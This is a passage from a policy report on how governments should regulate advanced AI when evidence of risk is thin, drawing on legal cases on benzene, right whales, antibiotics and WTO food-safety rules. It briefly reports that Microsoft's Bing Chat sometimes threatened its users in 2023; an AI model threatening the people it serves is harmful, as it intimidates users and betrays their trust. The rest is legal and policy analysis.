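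Some academics had already proposed a focus on marginal risk, but they asked for less. In September 2024, seventeen researchers, including Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). California's governor was then deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on the developers of the most advanced models. He vetoed it. The researchers wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They worried that major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. For example, the European Union's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the researchers said there was no solid evidence for that threshold.

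They never define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be, but they plainly do not mean every rule. The same essay recommends studying transparency requirements and a registry of capable models, testing for dangerous capabilities before release, and a system for reporting harm afterwards. It also proposes a blueprint that matches possible events, such as a model gaining a certain ability, to policies that governments would adopt if those events occurred. People who disagree about whether an event will happen could still agree on what to do if it did. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that AI safety researchers had been promoting, under which a developer must add certain safeguards if its model reaches a given capability.

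Casado also defines marginal risk more strictly than the academics do. He means a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change of policy, while they mean any additional risk compared with existing technology. Suppose an AI model makes ordinary hacking of computer networks ten times cheaper. The academics would count that as a large marginal risk, but Casado might count none, because hacking is an old crime.

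Casper and colleagues object to both positions. Their main complaint is that a high standard of evidence can make evidence harder to get, since developers hold much of the relevant data and disclose it selectively. If nobody may compel disclosure until someone has shown a risk, and nobody can show the risk without the data, the standard is impossible to meet. This is a strong reply to Casado but less damaging to the seventeen academics, who also wanted more transparency. Casper and colleagues do complain that the academics' milestones were too vague for anyone to tell when policymakers had reached them. They also found that five of the seventeen had links to for-profit companies, including a vice-presidency at Meta, that the essay did not disclose. Those links are a good reason to read the essay carefully, though they don't show that it is wrong.

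Marginal risk is also hard to judge because the baseline changes with each new model. Suppose each new model raises beginners' success at some dangerous task by two percentage points over the last public model. A regulator who compares each model with its predecessor will always find a small increase, and after ten models the total will be 20 points. A regulator who compares every model with a search engine will see the whole increase, but will then penalise the tenth developer for abilities that nine others already sell. The latest public model is therefore the right baseline for deciding whether restricting one more model would do any good, while a fixed baseline is better for deciding whether models of this kind need rules at all. When Anthropic said in June 2026 that other public models could find the same software weaknesses, it made a reasonable point about the restriction on Fable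 5 but did not show that the ability was harmless.

### The value of waiting

A company unsure whether to build a factory may do better by waiting a year to see whether customers want the product. Economists call this freedom to decide later a real option. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to regulators in *The Value of Waiting* (2025). Rinehart argues that a regulator's choice is always between acting now and keeping its authority in reserve. A regulator that waits may learn where the problems are and write a better rule. On this view, a rule adopted now has to do enough good to outweigh both its harms and the lost chance of a better rule. Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already bear on it.

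The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, made the same case to the White House science office in 2025. It recommended "strategic forbearance", meaning that agencies enforce general laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while they collect evidence about AI. Its economists stress that rules are hard to remove, because no market process eliminates a bad regulation the way customers abandon a bad product. For example, one American safety standard requires cars to have foot-operated brakes, which made sense until companies began designing cars without drivers. General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car in January 2018. The regulator took 15 months just to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew the request in 2020.

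ICLE's model of good regulatory restraint is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from writing safety rules to protect space tourists unless a serious incident occurred. Companies had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and get their consent. A thriving industry followed, and the FAA now has flight data to base rules on.

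The example fits dangerous AI badly, because the Act let the FAA keep protecting everyone who was not aboard. Congress delayed rules only for risks that passengers had agreed to take. A hospital patient whose records disappear in an AI-assisted cyberattack has not agreed to any such risk, and is more like someone living under the rocket's flight path. The delay has also outlasted its original 2012 deadline, because Congress has extended the ban on passenger rules several times, most recently to 2028.

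Option value favours delay only if a premature rule is harder to reverse than the harm it would prevent. Sometimes it is, but ICLE recommends that future AI rules expire on a set date and face periodic review, and a rule that lapses after a year does little to limit later choices. ICLE also wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies design and train AI models. That would be a large commitment based on the same incomplete evidence, and it would prevent anyone from learning how such state laws work in practice. ICLE's most striking figure, an estimate that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost firms more than $1 trillion over ten years, concerns the cost of conflicting laws rather than premature ones.

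Delay also has value only if the regulator learns something in the meantime that could change its decision, and a later calculation in this report tests how much that is worth. *Radical Optionality*, a set of proposals for governing AI under deep uncertainty, agrees that governments should keep their options open but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Rinehart's. Some preparation cannot wait, because building an institution that can govern very advanced AI takes years, and a government that starts only when the danger is clear will not have the option to act. The regulator in the running example has that option only if it already has powers, money and staff who can read a test report.

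### Laws that demand more evidence

US courts rarely order agencies to commission studies, but some statutes set a threshold that thin evidence cannot meet. The leading case is about benzene, a component of petrol that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. It had good evidence that benzene caused cancer at high exposures but little evidence about exposures of ten parts per million or below. Like the EPA with chloroform, it assumed that no dose was safe, and it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could achieve.

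In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure. Justice John Paul Stevens, in an opinion that three colleagues joined in whole or in part, held that OSHA must find a significant risk at the existing limit before lowering it. He did not require scientific certainty, and he let OSHA make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists support. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, Chief Justice Warren Burger added that an agency with little evidence of a health risk should avoid "extravagant and comprehensive regulation".

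If Congress wrote the same threshold into an AI statute, many current evaluations would probably not meet it. The developers that added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests were free to do so. But a regulator that imposed limits because it could not rule out a danger would be reasoning much as OSHA did about benzene, and it would need a better test to win in court.

Justice Thurgood Marshall gave the best answer to this in his dissent, which three other members of the U.S. Supreme Court joined. He wrote that nobody could yet calculate how dangerous low exposures to benzene were, and that later research might show the danger was considerable. If the government had to find a significant risk first, it would often be powerless to protect workers while scientists looked for the answer. Later events partly supported him, since OSHA collected more evidence and adopted the same limit of one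 part per million in 1987, seven years after it lost the case.

Even Stevens allowed OSHA to require air monitoring and medical tests at exposure levels too low for it to restrict, partly so that it could check its assumptions. OSHA later required health checks for workers exposed to dust in cottonseed mills. According to the Justice Department, the government had found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower exposure limits there, but medical experts unanimously recommended the checks, in part to gather the evidence needed for a proper estimate. The D.C. Circuit upheld the requirement. A similar AI law might let a regulator demand test results even when its evidence is too weak to support a ban.

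#### Lobsters and telephones

The D.C. Circuit limited precaution more directly in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023). Fewer than 400 North Atlantic right whales survive, and some die after getting tangled in fishing rope. Investigators can rarely trace the rope to a particular fishery, so the Service had to estimate how many whales lobster gear kills. Where the data were uncertain, it deliberately made pessimistic assumptions because it believed the Endangered Species Act required it to give whales the benefit of the doubt. It based that belief on the same congressional report that the Miccosukee Tribe had quoted about the snail kite.

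The judges rejected this reading. They held that the Act requires the Service to predict what is likely to happen, using the best available data, and does not require it to presume the worst. If the Service has no substantial basis for predicting a harm, it must leave that harm out of its analysis. The ruling does not require new research, but it has a similar effect in practice, since an agency that cannot fill a gap with a pessimistic guess must find data or do without the restriction. However, the ruling concerned only one statute, and a preventive law like the one behind the leaded petrol decision would leave more room for caution.

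The D.C. Circuit also dealt with old evidence in *Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission* (2021). The FCC limits people's exposure to radio waves from phones and other devices. It had set the limits in 1996, and in 2019 it closed an inquiry into whether they were still adequate without changing them. The judges gave the FCC a high degree of deference because the question was technical and the decision not to change a rule is usually left to the agency. The FCC still lost on most points. It had answered the evidence about cancer, but it had not properly explained why the old limits still protected people from other illnesses, why they were safe for children and long-term users, or what difference newer technology made.

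A developer could quote this ruling against a regulator that relied on tests of last year's model without discussing what had changed. But the court asked the FCC for a better explanation, not a new study, and the agency had lost because it had taken no action. A safety group could also use the decision against a regulator that took no action on a new model because its predecessor had passed a test. A different appeals court has gone further in faulting agencies that left uncertainties unresolved, in cases about cruise ships in Glacier Bay and about grizzly bears.

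#### A partial duty to do research

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own projects and of the private projects they approve. In June 2023, Congress amended the act to provide that an agency need not undertake new scientific or technical research unless it is "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" and the cost and time involved are not unreasonable.

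The clause applies only when an agency decides which level of review a project needs, either a full environmental impact statement or a shorter assessment. A White House council had set a similar test for the contents of full statements, but withdrew it with the rest of its regulations under the Act in 2025. The clause mainly protects agencies from demands for research, and obliges them to do research only by implication.

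It would be a sensible pattern for an AI law, though it has nothing to do with restricting AI models. In the running example, the regulator would ask whether the independent test could change its choice between a ban, a partial limit and no action. If every plausible result would lead to the same partial limit, the test would not be essential. If the test might change the choice, the regulator would still have to decide whether three months was a reasonable time, which depends on what the model could do to people in that time.

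#### Gold standard science

President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14303 of May 2025, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", is more sceptical of precaution. It requires federal agencies to use science that is, among other things, reproducible, transparent and open about uncertainty. Officials should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires them to or the assumptions are otherwise relevant to the decision. The order cites the lobster case as an example of past mistakes.

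The White House science office issued guidance on the order in June 2025, and agencies published plans to carry it out that August. The order applies until a president revokes it, but it neither creates rights that a developer could enforce in court nor requires agencies to commission studies. It raises the standard of evidence that officials are supposed to use, which will be hardest to meet in young sciences such as AI evaluation. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order, fearing that political appointees would use its standards to discard findings they disliked.

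The administration has not been consistent about this with AI. On June 2, 2026, Trump issued another order, which created a classified process for testing AI models. Secrecy may be necessary when a test describes how to attack a power station, but it prevents outsiders from reproducing the test.

### Evidence before any rule, or only before costly ones

Casado wants evidence before any departure from existing law, so he would probably object even to a new requirement that developers publish test results. Rinehart and ICLE take a similar view, though ICLE encourages agencies to run pilot programmes and grant temporary exemptions, which would produce evidence. The seventeen academics want a high standard of evidence only for policies that commit a government heavily. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development but support policies that would be worth having even if the risk were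 negligible. Casado would tell the regulator in the example to use its existing powers over fraud and computer crime. The academics would probably let it demand the developer's data today but would ask for better evidence before a ban.

In its introduction to a later interview with Casado, his firm, a16z, still asks that new AI laws be evidence-based and clearly define marginal risks. The academics have become more specific about the rules they would accept now. In July 2025, all seventeen joined a longer article recommending that governments require the major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers who test models.

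Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main view and refined it. Narayanan still expects AI to transform the economy over decades, as he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. But the two concede that slow adoption gives no reassurance about misuse, because a criminal does not have to wait for a large organisation to adopt a new tool. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, May 2026) argues that a measure needs stronger justification if it restricts people before there is clear evidence of harm, burdens companies for what criminals do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these it does, the stronger the justification must be.

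They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. They put voluntary testing before release, then a rumoured White House plan, low on their scale, and say it could give defenders time to prepare. They doubt that tougher restrictions would achieve much, because rivals can match the best models within months. They would rather spend on resilience, meaning defences that work whoever has the technology. But a hospital may need only a few months to repair its software, so the short delay they dismiss could be valuable if people used it for the resilience work they recommend.

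The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic that June was extraordinary. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, acknowledges that Mythos "altered the calculus", but he still does not support restrictions. He objects that companies now need approval from officials who set their standards in secret, which he calls an ad hoc licensing regime. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* also criticises the White House for intervening over Mythos without specific legal authority or clear thresholds, and blames the lack of earlier regulation. Researchers had warned for years that AI models would come to matter for national security, but legislators waited for better evidence, and officials had to improvise when it arrived.

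## The case for acting provisionally while gathering evidence

A regulator that cannot yet decide whether to restrict an AI model can still order the developer to hand over its internal test results by the end of the week. Such an order both regulates the developer and gives the regulator evidence. People who favour acting provisionally therefore argue that governments need not choose between acting and investigating. They want a government that knows little about a risk to begin with rules that will help it learn more. If it also restricts something in the meantime, they think it should have to look for better evidence and then reconsider the restriction.

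### How a demand for evidence can suppress it

Casper and colleagues argue that the evidence a government sees about AI is a biased sample, partly because developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it, although other researchers could have learned from one.

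Suppose that 20 out of every 100 internal tests of AI models produce alarming results. If companies publish all 80 reassuring results but only five of the alarming ones, outsiders will see alarming results in five of 85 tests, or about 6%, when the true figure is 20%. If companies keep disclosing results in the same way, waiting for another 100 tests will give outsiders twice as many results, but the share that are alarming will still appear to be about 6%.

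Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an opposing lawyer may obtain an engineer's email about a design fault. So a government that waits for proof of danger may be relying on companies to record and publish facts that could lose them a lawsuit.

Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with process rules. If a government makes too many companies register their models, some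 will fill in forms unnecessarily, but without any registration, officials may not know which models exist.

The argument is most convincing when somebody already has the missing evidence and a rule can require them to disclose it. But a developer may not know whether a beginner using its model could grow a pathogen. Someone would have to run an experiment to find out, which takes time however the law is written. Disclosure also does little about harms that are hard to measure. For example, developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler prejudices in how it describes people tend to survive the training.

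### Fifteen goals, by what they would reveal

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for AI regulation, most of which apply only to developers of the most advanced systems. The goals can be grouped by what officials would learn from them.

| What officials would learn | What governments would do |
|---|---|
| Which models exist and what went into them | Make developers register their models, document each model's scale and intended behaviour, and document their computing resources |
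| How dangerous the models are | Set up a public AI institute, and require risk assessments both by the developer and by an independent body |
| What developers do about the danger | Require plans for reducing risks, a description of security measures, and a record of any procedure for shutting a model down |
| What happens once people use the models | Require monitoring reports, incident reports and labels on AI-generated content |
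| Whether the developers' accounts are reliable | Give officials full documents and the public redacted ones, let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, and protect whistleblowers |

In the running example, the developer's own risk assessment would help most, because the regulator could get it within days. Registration would have helped earlier, because officials would have known the new model was coming while there was still time to arrange a test. Incident reports would help later, if at all.

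Comparing documents in court is the most original idea on the list. If one developer had not tested its models with the tools attackers use and all its rivals had, a judge could hold the omission against it. Developers would then have a reason to match the industry's best practice, and writing dangers down would be less of a liability than failing to look for them. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions Casper and colleagues examined had adopted this idea. The European Union had adopted the other 14 goals on the list at least in part, whereas Britain had adopted only one, a public institute. Several jurisdictions have since passed new AI laws.

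None of the 15 goals would ban a model or require a developer to fix a danger it had found. That makes the list easier to accept, but it also means a government could achieve all 15 and still have no power over the model in the example.

### Where the academics agree

The seventeen academics who asked for a high standard of evidence in 2024 have since moved closer to this view. In a longer July 2025 article that they helped write, they concede that industries, including tobacco, have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, preferably by outside testers who disclose how long they had, how much access they got and whether the developer paid them. They also recommend that governments track the harm that models cause after release and help scientists work out where they agree.

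Bommasani and colleagues reached similar conclusions a month earlier in their report for California's governor. The two documents share several authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The California report calls its approach "trust but verify": developers know their technology best and should publish what they know, but others should be able to check it. It cites an index of 14 major developers' openness in 2024, in which the companies scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing how people use their models.

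Bommasani and colleagues suggest several ways to check what developers publish. One is a legal safe harbour for good-faith safety research, because many companies' terms of service forbid the probing it involves, and researchers who find a flaw risk losing their accounts or being sued. Another is protection for whistleblowers who report serious risks even where nobody has broken a law, since a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without doing anything illegal.

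For harm after release, they recommend a reporting system like those for aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and optional for users. The list of reportable harms would start short, because officials elsewhere have been overwhelmed by trivial reports, and would grow as regulators learned what to look for. They also suggest that a developer that had tested its model thoroughly before release might be excused from mandatory reporting, which seems mistaken because the incidents most worth hearing about are the ones that thorough testing missed.

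All these authors therefore want governments to make rules that produce evidence, and they favour many of the same ones. They disagree more about which developers the rules should cover. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on training computation, like the one in the EU's AI Act, as the best available until governments can evaluate models well themselves. The July 2025 article warns against relying on them absolutely, because computation is a poor guide to danger. Bommasani and colleagues want the threshold to suit the purpose of the rule, and they note that different quantities become measurable at different times. Before training begins, a developer can estimate how much computation it will use, but test results come later and effects on society later still. This supports using a computation threshold, as Casper and colleagues propose, for a rule that requires developers to register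 models before training, because there are no test results at that point.

The two sides also differ over marginal risk, which the academics want policymakers to focus on. Casper's group proposes rules that do not depend on any particular risk, so they can take effect before anyone measures marginal risk. Both sides accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone outright restrictions, so they are closer on that question than their rhetoric suggests.

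### Provisional measures in trade law

Evidence-seeking rules do not tell the regulator what to do about the model while the evidence comes in. International trade law has had an answer to that kind of question since 1995. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health, which generally forbids members to maintain health measures without sufficient scientific evidence. Otherwise a government could invent a health scare to keep out foreign goods. Article 5.7 makes an exception for provisional measures, and in *Japan – Agricultural Products* (1999) the WTO's appeal judges divided it into four conditions:

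1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The government seeks the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of the risk.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

A government must meet the first two conditions to adopt a measure and the last two to keep it. If it fails any of them, it loses the exception.

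The dispute was about the codling moth, an insect whose larvae eat fruit. Japan required exporters to treat their fruit against the moth and to prove that the treatment worked on each variety, even if they had already proved it for another variety of the same fruit. The United States argued that results for one variety carried over to others. An expert who advised the original panel thought neither side's position was scientific. Most experiments had found no difference between varieties and a few had found one, but the expert thought that assuming every variety would behave alike was also something like intuition. The expert regretted that nobody had run a research programme to find out.

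Japan lost on the last two conditions. The judges said that Article 5.7 requires a government to seek information that bears on the risk, though not to obtain any particular result. The information Japan had collected did not address the central question of whether differences between varieties changed how well the treatment worked. How long a government may take to review its rule depends on how hard the information is to get and on the nature of the measure. Japan had been required to review its rule since January 1995, and the original panel had found that the necessary information would be relatively easy to collect.

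AI regulators could repeat Japan's mistake by making developers test every new model, and accumulating hundreds of results, without ever studying how well one model's results predict its successor's. The regulator in the running example needs that information. If an AI law copied Article 5.7, the regulator could restrict the new model based on its predecessor's results, but would then have to investigate whether those results apply to the new one.

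Article 5.7 also applies only when the evidence is too weak for an adequate risk assessment. The appeal judges held this in a later dispute about Japanese controls on imported apples, ruling that lingering scientific uncertainty is not enough. Prevost (2005) concludes that this and earlier rulings confine precaution in the agreement almost entirely to Article 5.7, whose requirements she calls "rigorous, yet realistic". Those requirements exist mainly to catch protectionism. An AI regulator may be less protectionist, but a duty to keep investigating would be useful even if nobody doubted its motives.

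### The antibiotics that farmers fed to pigs

European Union law offers another model. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the EU's national governments, banned four antibiotics that farmers mixed into feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drugs and spread to people, making related medicines ineffective. Nobody had proved that this was happening. According to *Precautionary Principle*, a note on the case in the German Law Journal, an EU working group was studying resistance and was due to report in mid-1999, about six months after the ban.

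Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, one of the banned antibiotics, sued to have the ban annulled. The EU's own scientific committee had examined the Danish data on the drug, found insufficient evidence of a risk and advised against withdrawing it. But in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban. The court explained its reasoning in a press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

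The judges first said that a public authority must carry out a scientific risk assessment, as thorough as the urgency allows, before it takes a preventive measure. It cannot act on "mere conjecture" or aim for zero risk. It must consult the competent scientific committee, even if no statute says so, unless it has an equally good scientific basis of its own. But it need not wait until the reality and seriousness of the risk are fully apparent.

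Deciding what to do about the risk is then a political matter, which the judges left to the Council. An authority may depart from its scientists' advice if it carefully and impartially examines all the relevant evidence, including the scientists' reasoning. The judges found that protecting human health justified the Council's departure from that advice.

Another producer, Alpharma, also lost its challenge to the ban on bacitracin zinc, even though the Council had sought no scientific opinion on that antibiotic. The judges held that the Council knew enough about other antibiotics in the same class and could exclude from feed any of them that doctors also used. An AI regulator might reason similarly from one model to others of the same type, though models with the same design can differ more in their abilities than two related drugs do.

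The ruling contrasts with the American chloroform case, in which the Environmental Protection Agency accepted its experts' finding but did not apply it. The Council had disagreed with its committee and explained why. The American statute also required the agency to use the best available science, while the EU's judges let politicians decide how much risk the public should bear. Under the European approach, the regulator in the running example could restrict the model before the laboratory reported, but only after studying the evidence it had and taking expert advice.

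Pfizer and Alpharma had also asked for the ban to be suspended while their cases were pending, so the court had to decide who should bear the harm from delay. Its president refused the request in 1999. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, he thought that an increase in resistance could not be ruled out and would have very serious consequences, because doctors could lose effective treatments for some infections. Three years of lost sales were also serious for the companies, but money can compensate for them.

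### If-then commitments and expiry dates

Both legal models give officials a lot of discretion. An if-then commitment gives them less, because a developer or a government announces in advance which test result will trigger which safeguard. For example, a regulator might state that if an independent laboratory finds that a model can break into a typical company network unaided, the developer must restrict the model's hacking abilities to verified customers. It is easier to agree on the response before anyone knows which company it will affect.

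Several developers have made such commitments voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues describe how some of them worked in 2025. Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It added them to Claude Opus 4 as a provisional measure after tests were inconclusive. Google sets an early warning threshold below the level it considers dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the early warning threshold for cyberattacks, which meant that a revised version might reach the dangerous level within months. Google defined that level as the ability to cut the resources needed for a serious attack to roughly a tenth.

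An early warning gives a company time to build a safeguard before the danger arrives. But a company that writes its own commitments can change them, and it usually runs the tests that would trigger them. A legislature could put the triggers into law and have someone else do the testing. It would then have to keep the law up to date, since a test that is hard this year may be trivial next year. Commitments should also specify what happens if a test is inconclusive or if nobody runs it, so that a company can't avoid the safeguard by skipping the test.

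Review and expiry clauses limit how long a rule lasts, but if officials do nothing, a rule with a review clause continues and one with an expiry clause ends. An expiry clause therefore requires whoever wants to keep the rule to act, while a review clause requires action from whoever wants to end it.

It also matters whether the measure that expires is a restriction or a permission. EU law on veterinary medicines used to allow provisional limits on drug residues in food when officials could not yet set definitive ones, as long as human health was not at risk. Each provisional limit lasted as long as officials expected the necessary studies to take, and they could extend it only once. A drug's maker had a strong reason to finish the studies, because without a limit it could lose the right to sell the drug for use in farm animals.

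A temporary restriction on an AI model creates the opposite incentive. If it lapses after three months, the developer gains by delaying the laboratory's access. The regulator can prevent this by pausing the three months whenever the developer withholds something the testers need. But the regulator may be in no hurry to learn that its restriction was unnecessary, so the period should keep running when the regulator causes the delay.

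### Do temporary rules stay?

People who favour waiting argue that a rule is easy to adopt and hard to remove, and these examples partly support them. Japan kept its rule on fruit varieties until it lost a case at the WTO. The EU's antibiotics regulation required the European Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000, but in practice the ban was not provisional. Pfizer never regained its market, and from 2006 the EU banned all antibiotics as growth promoters. The longer ban may have been right, since the danger of resistance was real.

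Some restrictions end quickly. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days, apparently without an expiry date forcing it to. Anthropic and its customers had a strong interest in ending them. Rules that cost each company only a little are more likely to linger, because no company gains much by fighting them. That is a reason to put expiry dates on registration and reporting rules, which seem harmless, as well as on bans.

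Legislators can also extend an expiry date. Congress has repeatedly extended its temporary ban on safety rules for space passengers, which shows that a decision not to regulate can become entrenched too.

### What disclosure costs

Casper's group says its goals would impose only a light burden, and notes that leading developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. That is true of the largest companies, but it doesn't show that the burden would be light for a small company that has promised nothing. The distinction between process and substance is also less clear in practice. Filling out a registration form takes an afternoon, but if a law required an independent assessment before release, the developer might lose three months of sales, as it would under a three-month ban.

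Bommasani and colleagues take these drawbacks more seriously. Disclosure can give away trade secrets or show attackers where a model is weak, and an American law that compels companies to publish information may violate their freedom of speech. Courts are more likely to uphold such a law if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial. The amount of computation used to train a model probably meets that description, but an opinion on whether the model endangers the public may not. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the industry is so secretive that it could disclose much more with little harm. Companies already hold most of the information, and they can give the sensitive parts to officials alone. This argument is plausible for the first round of disclosure but will become less so as governments ask for more.

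Governments also have to pay people to read the information they collect. According to Bommasani and colleagues, processing mandatory reports of cyberattacks may cost the US agency responsible billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger. Companies may not fully comply with reporting rules, just as doctors and manufacturers often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it.

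Some companies worry that disclosure will lead to tougher rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only because people found the information persuasive, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. This is a good answer if the information is balanced. But most of their 15 goals involve documenting risks and what developers do about them, and few involve documenting benefits. A legislature that read only those documents could easily conclude that a useful model was not worth having.

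### Choosing the interim rule

Gathering evidence takes time, and a government must decide whether to allow the model on the market in the meantime. Article 5.7 and the *Pfizer* ruling set out how to make that decision and what the government must do afterwards, but they leave the decision itself to the government. The provisional view is close here to the view that regulators may act on the evidence they have, but it adds a duty to keep gathering evidence. People who think old test results are too weak to justify any restriction will still object to one that lasts three months.

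Under American law, a regulator may not gain much latitude by calling its decision temporary, as the chloroform case showed. A regulator that wanted more freedom to act provisionally would need a statute granting it, preferably one that also imposed duties like those in Article 5.7.

In the running example, a reasonable interim rule would probably start with an order for the developer's internal results, which takes little time or money. If those results and the tests of the model's predecessor both pointed to a danger of cyberattacks, the regulator could limit the model's hacking abilities until the laboratory reported, and leave its other abilities unrestricted. The case for a short delay is stronger if the developer intends to publish the model's weights, because publication, unlike a delay, can't be reversed.

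## Whether waiting for better information ever ends

Better evidence is always possible. After the independent laboratory has reported on the new AI model, somebody could ask for a second laboratory, a longer test or a trial with real beginners. Critics of a duty to commission studies therefore argue that a regulator who must wait for better information will never act. This is the Zeno-style objection, named after Zeno of Elea, the Greek philosopher who argued that a runner can never finish a race because he must cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on for ever.

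In Zeno's paradox, a runner must cover infinitely many stretches, each half as long as the one before. Runners still finish because each stretch also takes half as much time, so the total time is finite. Studies don't get shorter in this way, so the regulator seems worse off than the runner. But people who object that waiting for better information never ends may have any of three problems in mind: no study removes all doubt, the model may change before the study ends, and nobody can say how much study is enough without studying that question too.

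### Doubt that never reaches zero

Suppose a regulator starts with a 50% doubt about its conclusion, and each study halves the doubt. One study would leave 25%, four would leave about 3% and ten would leave about 0.05%, but no number of studies would leave zero. A law that required certainty would therefore prevent the regulator from ever acting.

A law that demanded 95% confidence would not make a regulator wait for ever, because the regulator would reach that level after the fourth study. If each study took three months, the wait would be a year, which might be far too long. Hardly anyone who asks for more evidence demands certainty. Justice Stevens expressly did not demand it in the benzene case, and the seventeen academics asked only for a high standard, so the objection that the waiting would never end fails against them.

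The argument that waiting never ends is stronger against people who don't say what their standard is. If a developer asks for "more evidence" without saying how much, it can repeat the request after every study, and the regulator will wait as long as it would under a rule that demanded certainty. A regulator can protect itself by announcing, before the first study, what result would be enough.

### Measuring something that changes

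An evidence threshold is less help if the model being tested keeps changing. If a test takes three months and the developer replaces its model every two, the results will describe a model that is no longer current. A regulator that needed test results for the current model would never have them, however low the standard of proof. AI models change quickly enough for this to be a real difficulty.

The problem is older than AI. Scientists who monitor the grizzly bears around Yellowstone National Park once estimated that they would need seven or eight years of counts to notice if the population stopped growing. Growth did slow, probably from 2000 or 2001, and they took about ten years to detect it, according to van Manen, Costello and colleagues (2013) in *Response of Yellowstone Grizzly Bears to Changes in Food Resources*. The latest figures available in 2007 still partly reflected the population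 of the 1990s.

A regulator can deal with a developer changing its model before testing finishes in several ways. It can use a faster test, even if the test is less accurate. It can make the developer keep the old model on the market until the laboratory has finished testing the new one. Or it can work out what the old model's results imply about its successor, as the regulator in the running example must do with its six-month-old tests. The objection is therefore decisive only against a rule that requires a current test while letting the developer keep changing the model, and lowering the threshold would not save that rule.

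### Studying how much to study

Economists usually advise people to gather information until the cost of the next piece equals its expected benefit. Someone shopping for shoes can follow this advice because experience tells them roughly what they would gain from visiting one more shop. But a regulator facing an unfamiliar technology may have no idea what it would gain from one more study.

A regulator could run a pilot to find out how useful the full study would be. But it would then have to decide how much to spend on the pilot, and might want some research on that first. Each decision about research calls for more research, with no natural end. Vermeule (2017) discusses this infinite regress in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* and concludes that, when the value of further information is itself unknown, any stopping point is partly arbitrary.

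Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, illustrates the point with a comparison from the economist Leif Johansen. People picking mushrooms in a big forest can explore for a while, but at some point they have to start picking or they will go home with nothing. There may be better mushrooms a little further on, but the pickers can't find out without walking there, so they have to stop exploring "on an intuitive basis".

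Vermeule distinguishes two kinds of reason. A first-order reason favours one option over the others, such as evidence that the mushrooms are better to the north. A second-order reason favours choosing some option, even if nothing favours a particular one, such as the fact that it will soon be dark. He thinks officials often have good second-order reasons after their first-order reasons have run out.

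His example is the flat-tailed horned lizard of the Sonoran Desert. Scientists used to estimate its numbers by counting droppings, until everyone agreed that the method was worthless. A newer method, catching and marking lizards, had not yet produced reliable figures. The government first proposed protecting the lizard in 1993, then withdrew the proposal several times, and environmental groups challenged the withdrawals in court. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the latest withdrawal because the evidence did not show that the lizard was surviving across most of its range, though it did not show that the lizard was disappearing either. A dissenting judge called the matter "anybody's guess" and would have deferred to the government's judgment.

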